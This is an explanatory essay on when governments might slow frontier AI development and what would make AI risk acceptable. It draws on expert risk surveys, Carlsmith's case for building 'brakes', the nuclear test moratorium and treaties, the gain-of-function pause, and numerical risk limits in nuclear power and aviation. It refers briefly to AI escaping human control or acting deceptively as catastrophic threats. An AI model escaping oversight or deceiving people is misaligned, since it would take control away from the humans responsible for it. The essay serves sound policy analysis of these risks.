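# When governments would accept slower AI development, and what would make the risk acceptable

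## What a slower path means and when a risk counts as acceptable

Artificial intelligence (AI) grows more capable every few months, and some of the people who build it think it could one day kill much of humanity or permanently take away people's control over their own future. Experts worry that this could happen if people use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Governments can let development continue at full speed, slow it, or pause it. A slower path is any policy that makes more capable AI arrive later than it otherwise would.

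A government weighing such a policy has to set a condition for slowing, which is the kind of accident, test result or forecast that would be bad enough to justify it. It also has to set a condition for proceeding, which is what would justify never slowing at all or starting again after a stop. A country can easily have one without the other. It might stop in alarm after an accident without knowing what would let it start again, or it might write careful tests for every new system without deciding what happens if all the developers fail them.

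Slower paths differ in how much they forbid. Pacing limits how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. A pause temporarily stops specified development, with an end date or a condition for resuming. A halt bans building AI above some level, usually superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work), until stated conditions are met. Any of these would first affect frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models. One reason for urgency is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up progress by doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. A government that waits for clear evidence may then have less time to act than it expected.

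A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which the rules forbid an activity. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a developer makes to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early paper on applying the idea to advanced AI, groups these arguments by the reason for thinking the system is safe. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls may prevent one, or the system may be trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful AI, credible AI advisers might judge it safe. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Rival states need it even when both want to slow down, because neither will trust the other to comply.

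### Two standards

People may judge whether a risk is "acceptable" by an absolute or a comparative standard. Under an absolute standard, the risk must be below a fixed level, such as the numerical limits that nuclear power and aviation regulators use. Under a comparative standard, the test is whether slowing lowers total risk by enough to outweigh its drawbacks, which include delayed benefits and the chance that rivals do not slow.

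An invented example shows how a project can fail an absolute standard but pass a comparison with the alternative. Suppose a government's advisers put the chance of catastrophe from the next generation of AI at 2%, and the law sets the limit at 0.1%. The project fails the absolute standard because its risk is twenty times the limit. Now suppose that a two-year pause would let researchers reduce the risk to 1%, but that a rival state with less careful developers, whose system would carry a 2.5% risk, has a 75% chance of building first if the pause goes ahead. If only the first system built poses a risk, the risk after pausing is 0.75 × 2.5% + 0.25 × 1%, or about 2.1%. Adding 0.2 points for the diseases and disasters that safe AI would have prevented in those two years brings the total for pausing to about 2.3%. Going straight on, at 2%, is therefore the better option. That result depends on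 the rival. Pausing becomes better if the chance that the rival builds first falls below about 53%, and if the rival is certain to stop too, the total for pausing falls to 1.2%.

One reason to set a fixed limit on acceptable risk is that repeated gambles add up. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a society that accepts a chance of extinction whenever the prize is large enough will accept it again and again. Ten gambles at 5% leave a 60% chance of survival, and a hundred leave about 0.6%. Promising to set the limit later doesn't help, since the society can make the same promise next time. The post allows two exceptions, both of which depend on comparing AI with the alternative: when AI lowers other extinction risks by at least as much as it adds, and when the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny. A commenter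 disputes the premise that the gambles would continue, arguing that if safe superintelligence brought lasting security, building it would end them.

The comparative standard has its own practical weakness, which is that it requires many more numbers than an absolute standard. In the invented case, a modest change in one of them, the guess about the rival, reverses the answer, so anyone who wants to press on could inflate that guess. An absolute standard requires only one estimate and a limit, though somebody must still choose the limit and may have to make a comparison to do it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) frames the problem in roughly this way, as finding the largest probability of doom that a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth.

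### What experts estimate, and how they arrive at it

Both standards start from an estimate of the risk. Aviation regulators can count crashes, but there have been no AI catastrophes of the kind at issue here, so the figures in this debate come from asking people what they think.

The largest set of answers dates from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the probability that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents could give any number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. An official who quotes the mean therefore gives a risk about three times as high as one who quotes the median.

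Newer figures come from a standing panel that had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced it. Panel members answered questions in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, including the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median estimates for those years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

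This is the closest any of the surveys comes to what a government needs, because it compares two speeds of AI development, but it doesn't measure what a slowdown would achieve. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, which could be because the technology turned out to be hard rather than because governments slowed it. A country that slowed development by law might face the same dangerous systems a few years later, with the risk only partly reduced. The panel's median expert sees a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

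*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Their highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With pragmatic safeguards, five of the risks stayed above 10%. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that killed no one could qualify on financial losses alone.

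Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the standing panel's. Its experts put the chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2031 at no more than one in four. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks overlap, the Delphi experts also counted intangible harm, and their figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated against real-world frequencies.

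Well-known individuals' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary even more. Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%; Elon Musk at around 20%; Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at 10–25%; and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10–20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The figures aren't directly comparable, because some of these people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton called such numbers a wild guess and a "gut feeling".

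Forecasting records have not yet shown whose estimates of AI risk to believe. In a 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with proven records in predicting world events, put it at 0.4%. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, points out that survival to 2100 would barely help decide between the two groups, since one thought it 97% likely and the other 99.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups did about equally well on 38 nearer-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. The gap between estimates can be far larger when organisers pick people for their disagreement. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe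 by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Part of the disagreement is about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that may escape control. More than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks. The least worried were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts better, but it might equally be that people who find the worry implausible don't read about it. Only about one in ten of those he contacted replied.

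Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when the organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version of the 2023 question to their audience. Those people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the preoccupation with such risks, which they say draws attention from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among researchers, but thinks the models' answers probably reflect published polls and their own training.

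How much this uncertainty matters depends on the standard. If the limit is 0.1%, most of the figures above exceed it, and a government doesn't need to know whether the true risk is 2% or 20%. It does need to know if the limit is 5%, which falls between the two. The comparative standard also requires an estimate of how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, which hardly anyone has tried to elicit.

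### Carlsmith's case for having brakes

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, a frontier developer, but he writes only for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He thinks safe development depends on three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step brings. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

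In an earlier essay, Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation), and they must be able to stand still until the way is clear (restraint). These correspond roughly to the technical progress, evidence and institutions that proposals for slower AI require in different proportions.

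The argument for restraint is that safety work takes time, and if developers don't have enough time before the next, more dangerous system, nothing else they do will help. Carlsmith accuses opponents who admit that this situation is realistic of effectively planning to die in it. This won't persuade anyone who thinks AI is a controllable tool, and he sets those readers aside. He first wants governments to have the ability to slow down if stronger evidence arrives, which he calls "building the brakes".

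Carlsmith also considers when slowing AI development would be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence ended both, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He finds a reduction of that size easy to believe for a few years of delay, though perhaps not for decades. This is his own judgement, and no survey supports it. He is also wary of very high absolute standards for resuming development, such as a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement, because other dangers continue during a delay.

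He is more hopeful about rival countries than most people who talk of an arms race. Suppose a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing looks sensible if the competitor is racing, because it lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. But if the competitor holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few benefits would justify that. Each side's best move depends on what it expects of the other, so expecting a race can cause one. He concedes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless.

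Carlsmith thinks regulation within one country would follow a fairly familiar process: a company submits a safety case to a neutral regulator, which approves or rejects it. Regulation between rival countries is much harder. The United States would hesitate to show its most valuable methods to inspectors who might pass them to China, and leaked methods would speed up any secret project. Better algorithms also make limits on computing power less effective over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He still expects that a large coalition could keep the limits effective for at least a few years, which he considers the most valuable years for safety research.

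He argues for restraint but sees many dangers in it. He worries most about concentrated power, because an international regime might merge AI development into a single project or rely on one country's military supremacy for enforcement. Detecting secret research on algorithms could require frightening surveillance. Democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian states, which could then use AI to gain lasting dominance. A long delay extends the world's exposure to pandemics and nuclear war. Clumsy restrictions could provoke a backlash without improving safety, and held-back progress could build up into an "overhang" that later hits a society with no time to adapt. He notes that unrestrained development can also concentrate power, and that a slowdown could give countries time to build checks against it. But he accepts that, as the evidence comes in, the costs of the available forms of restraint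 may outweigh their benefits, even while a significant risk of losing control remains.

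## Two slowdowns governments accepted: nuclear tests and gain-of-function research

Carlsmith's account of the drawbacks and benefits of restraint is mostly forecast. Nuclear weapons and virology provide two useful precedents for what has persuaded governments to slow dangerous work. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, and in 1963 they gave up some kinds of test by treaty. From 2014 until December 2017, the US government withheld funding for certain gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly.

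### Fallout and the moratorium of 1958

Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers conducted 231 atmospheric tests, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified US documents with commentary. The American Bravo test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected 8, and contaminated about 5,000 square miles to a level hazardous to life. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one crewman's death. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing harmed health, although its own studies of radioactive strontium in food raised doubts.

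The decision to pause nuclear testing did not rest on an agreed estimate of the harm. The death toll that Burr and Montford cite comes from a US government study completed in 2001, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths. President Eisenhower worried more about his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in 1954, and he thought that accepting a moratorium would put pressure on the Russians. But his advisers were divided, and he did nothing for four years.

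In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests on its own, which put Washington under heavy pressure to follow. The same month a White House panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that a ban would preserve an American lead, because it expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether cheating could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries held last-minute tests before the test-ban talks opened on 31 October.

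The condition for slowing was therefore largely a scientific finding about detection, which three heads of government judged good enough. They set no proper condition for proceeding. The American offer ran for one year, and everyone hoped a permanent treaty would follow.

### Twenty inspections or three

The treaty talks soon stalled over underground tests. A small underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s its standard demand was 20 visits a year. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew that offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. By then Washington would settle for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. A misunderstanding made agreement harder. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary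 of Print Volume VII* describes informal conversations, held without an interpreter, after which the Soviets believed the American negotiator had offered two to four visits, though he insisted he had said eight to ten.

The figure of 20 came from the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred a year. Suppose, for simplicity, that inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test site. If a country hid five tests among the hundred tremors, 20 visits would give a 68% chance of catching at least one, eight visits 35%, and three visits 14%. Good intelligence could improve those odds by helping inspectors choose which tremors to investigate.

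Mistaken data made the problem look harder than it was. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new underground tests showed that many more earthquakes were indistinguishable from explosions. Burr and Montford explain that the US Air Force office behind this claim had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes by a significant factor. The Soviets rightly challenged the numbers, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. In the simplified example, halving the number of tremors would raise the value of eight visits from 35% to about 60%, close to the earlier figure for 20 visits.

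Better statistics might not have saved the comprehensive ban, because the Soviets objected to the visits themselves. More visits would have reassured Washington but also exposed more of what Moscow wanted to hide. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives the same reason, that Moscow had vastly exaggerated how many weapons it could deliver.

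Eisenhower's officials also disagreed about how much certainty they needed. Christian Herter, his second secretary of state, would have accepted an "imperfect" system that made cheating risky enough to deter, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. An agreement looked close in the spring of 1960, until the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May and the planned summit failed.

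The moratorium ended without any judgement on whether it had worked. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it was testing again. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, and atmospheric tests followed the next spring. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. That burst looks like the overhang that worries Carlsmith, although the Berlin crisis would probably have led to more testing anyway. A pause that preserves a lead appeals to the country that is ahead but gives the other a motive to break it. Bethe's panel had recommended a ban partly because the Americans were ahead, and a Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, gave that same lead as his country's reason for resuming tests.

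### What the 1963 treaty banned

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for a test ban using the comparative standard described in the previous section. He accepted that limited inspections carried some risk, but thought the United States would be in more danger if any country could test. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, thought only energetic testing could keep America superior.

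The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to agree on a test ban. When the final talks began in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out all inspections, so the negotiators turned to a limited ban that needed none. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory. It still allowed underground tests. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that the White House kept up testing and improved American monitoring, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

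The treaty was a clear success for public health because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, but it did very little to slow weapons development. Burr and Montford think it helped the superpowers' arms programmes by making underground tests routine. France and China refused to sign. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980.

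### Better detection, and the state of the ban today

As seismology improved, governments could agree to limit underground tests too. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped them at 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it until December 1990. Some American officials accused Moscow of exceeding the cap, but they relied on yield estimates that were too high because analysts had misjudged how differently the ground at the Soviet and Nevada test sites carries seismic waves. In 1988 the two countries ran joint experiments to measure each other's explosions, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the success of those experiments for the ratification.

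The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. It has 188 signatories but has never entered into force, because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. Even so, no state is openly violating it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the director of a group that campaigns for the treaty. Its monitoring network already operates and works better than the negotiators expected, but its short-notice inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

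That gap matters for very small explosions. By 2003 monitors could detect tests above one kiloton with high probability, but a weaker one may go unnoticed or be mistaken for an earthquake. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very low-yield test in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive. President Trump has also accused Russia, and both countries deny testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). He has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis", though his energy secretary said this did not mean explosive ones (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*).

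One of the oldest objections to a nuclear test ban, that countries could hide their tests, is still current. In 1958 the physicist Edward Teller argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion by weakening its contact with the surrounding rock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the US government set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel in September 2026 to mimic such a muffled test, the kind it suspects China of hiding. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

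The restraint on nuclear testing has lasted partly because the United States, the leader, still gains from it. It has conducted more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions. Experts quoted in Losey (2025) think that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up.

### The gain-of-function pause of 2014

In gain-of-function research, virologists deliberately make pathogens more dangerous to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines and treatments. The practice became notorious in 2012, when two groups reported making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* gives several safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 as the background to the pause. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention possibly exposed dozens of its staff to live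 anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. Neither accident involved gain-of-function work, but they undermined the assurance that careful laboratories would keep an enhanced virus contained.

On 17 October 2014 the White House surprised many researchers by announcing a pause in new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the decision "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

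This pause would end once the executive branch adopted a new policy on the research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. Nobody had to show that the risk had fallen below any particular level. The government expected to finish the policy in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014), but took more than two years longer.

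In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The assessment mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because data on human error in laboratories were too poor to support a reliable absolute probability. Outside the assessment, Lipsitch and a colleague, Thomas Inglesby, put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that a laboratory did this kind of influenza work. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 teams, estimated a probability many orders of magnitude lower.

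In 2016, the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended extra review for only a small subset of gain-of-function experiments. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing those experiments, and NIH lifted its funding pause the same day. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The framework set no numerical limit on risk. Because NIH is part of the department, the same organisation funded the research, wrote the rules and judged whether projects met them. The rules didn't cover privately funded work or research abroad without American money.

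### From a pause to a prohibition

That settlement lasted less than a decade. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2017 guidance and a broader policy from 2024. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the new policy the first explicit prohibition of such work.

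The new policy covers any biological agent. It forbids federal funding for research that could produce one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". A surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system would be one such consequence. Researchers must first judge their own proposals. A project is borderline if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of the seven outcomes, a threshold the policy does not quantify. Borderline projects go to a committee at their institution and then to a single independent board, which advises the funding agency.

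The policy also doesn't cite an estimate of the risk to explain why a ban replaced case-by-case review. The covid-19 pandemic came between the two, along with an unresolved argument over whether the virus came from a laboratory. The policy sets no condition under which the research could proceed, but it requires a review of the rules at least every four years.

The policy's critics include people who wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch thinks it could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to scare scientists away from infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected in a public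 statement that stopping such broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Private research remains the largest gap. The government says it would need new legislation to stop all American organisations from doing or funding the forbidden experiments. For now it can only warn institutions that they may lose federal money later if they continue. Purely computational work, including designing new organisms, also remains legal unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a restricted list.

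### How far either case resembles AI

The gain-of-function pause was easy to impose because the government was paying for the experiments. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so withholding grants would hardly affect them. A government that wanted to slow them would need legal power over private research, which American officials still lack for pathogens. The commercial stakes are also much greater for AI, since atmospheric nuclear tests were not a commercial product and a virologist who loses one grant can often study something else.

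Only four countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1961, and few have companies near the frontier of AI, but an agreement that some countries ignore could achieve less for AI than it did for nuclear tests. Fallout accumulates, so every test the superpowers gave up helped, even while France and China kept testing. If the danger from AI is that a single uncontrolled system causes a catastrophe, one country or company that ignores the agreement could undo most of the benefit. Pathogens are more like AI in this respect, since one escaped virus could cause a catastrophe.

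AI training is also harder to detect than an atmospheric test, which throws radioactive debris into air that other countries can sample. Large data centres are visible, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the computers inside are doing. That makes AI training more like underground testing, and checking an agreement would probably require some of the access that Khrushchev refused.

Governments limited nuclear testing even though the weapons had enormous military value, which may encourage advocates of an AI agreement. But the superpowers gave up only tests they could replace by moving underground. A similar agreement on AI might restrict what companies release to the public while leaving them free to build more capable systems in private. That would reduce some misuse but do little to address fears of losing control of AI, because a system can be dangerous inside the company that builds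 it.

Some scholars think the nuclear comparison is wrong. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, because it has uses throughout an economy and an army. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), object to keeping AI in a few hands because they think such limits are hard to enforce and leave society fragile when they fail. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents.

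Horowitz's point is a strong argument against banning AI in general. It is weaker against limiting the few largest training runs, which are expensive, distinct projects, more like weapons tests than like electricity. But the better algorithms that Carlsmith describes would let smaller projects catch up, so the limit would have to keep falling. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to this narrower limit, and the history of nuclear testing doesn't resolve it. The test ban survived more than a decade of French and Chinese atmospheric testing mainly because those tests did not threaten to end the world.

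The two sides in 1963 also didn't have to agree about the danger. At a White House meeting in April 1962, according to the Office of the Historian, everyone except Kennedy seemed to think that "radiation in milk was no real problem". Officials who thought so could still support the treaty, since it improved their country's image and let the weapons programme continue. Slowing AI would require governments to give up something they badly want, and they seem unlikely to do that unless they believe in the risk.

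## Numerical risk limits: from nuclear power and aviation to the EU code for AI

Regulators of nuclear reactors and airliners have numerical risk limits, which the nuclear test moratorium and the gain-of-function pause lacked. Several researchers and campaigners want governments to adopt such limits for AI. A limit could require developers to stop when the estimated risk was above it and allow them to continue once the risk was below it. This only works if someone can tell whether a system's risk is above or below the limit, which has been difficult even for reactors and aircraft.

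### Nuclear power

American power reactors ran for decades without a numerical safety goal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and left the regulator to decide what that meant. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that officials had no method for calculating the odds of a serious accident until a landmark study in 1975. Before then, engineers designed plants to cope with pessimistic accident scenarios and added further layers of protection, but did not quantify the remaining risk.

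In 1973 the regulator's staff suggested that a serious accident, meaning one that exceeded certain radiation doses, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Three years later the regulator's advisory committee proposed the same figure, but for an accident with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. This change made the standard much more lenient.

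After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission asked the NRC to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The advisory committee produced a trial set of rules in 1980, most of which had two numbers, an upper limit and a stricter goal. It based its limits on cancer deaths on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant that generated 10 billion kilowatt-hours killed an estimated 10 to 200 people, so the committee set an upper limit of 10 cancer deaths for a nuclear plant generating the same amount of electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

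The committee set a goal of a one in 10,000 chance per reactor-year for a large-scale melting of the reactor's fuel. It doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a plant did much better, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures are hard to model. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance that a plant would release a lot of radiation once its fuel had melted.

The goals the NRC adopted in 1986 compare the risk a reactor poses to people living nearby with the other risks they face. Their risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other causes of cancer. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The goals therefore limit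 the yearly risk to about one in 2 million for sudden death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

Estimating deaths from a reactor accident requires assumptions about wind, evacuation and medicine, so regulators often use the probability of an earlier step in the accident. NRC (1997) gives one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core as a "subsidiary objective" to the health goals. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of high-risk industries for a European think tank, says American operators have to demonstrate this figure. But the commissioners told NRC staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, and in 1997 the staff were using the goals without stating how confident they were in the estimates.

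For reactors, at least, experience provides a rough check. Power reactors around the world have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American goal, although the count combines reactors with very different designs and regulators.

### Aviation

American rules require that any failure that would normally destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets "extremely improbable" as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of catastrophic failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faulty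 aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that system failures on Concorde should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

Checking every hazard against that collective limit proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, one in a billion per flight hour. The limit thus came from an accident record, a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA has kept it because airliners built under the whole system of rules have proved acceptably safe in service. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure exactly at the limit would happen somewhere in the fleet about once every 67 years.

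No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of parts. Suppose a function has two independent systems, each failing about three times in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is roughly one in a billion. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire or a shared software error, the chance rises to about three in 10 million, more than 300 times higher. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to look for common causes as well as multiply the failure rates.

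The FAA also warns that a low calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Where no meaningful probability can be obtained, it relies on other evidence. Evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate how often an escape slide will fail in one, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It does not think crew errors can feasibly be quantified. For complex, highly connected systems, where exhaustive testing may be impossible, it accepts a disciplined design process with checks at each stage. AI has more in common with these exceptions than with a component such as a hydraulic pump.

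### Britain's bands of tolerable risk

British regulators divide risks into three bands. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an internal guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. For risks in between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator might therefore have to spend £5 million to prevent £3 million of expected harm.

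Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that, for the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. They add that critics find the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule vague and blame it for excessive caution.

Britain's numbers are not strict legal limits either. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), its targets for accidents are closer to reference levels, which officials derived from public inquiries and government policy. ONR's inspectors must assess plants against these targets or an equivalent, but operators don't have to use them. The original scheme was also never meant to set the same limits for every industry. According to an earlier account that ONR hosts, some hazards are more readily acceptable than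 others, but regulators always need to be clear about the size of a risk and the limits on it. When HSE consulted the public on extending the scheme beyond nuclear power, it received more than 150 responses, most of them favourable, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

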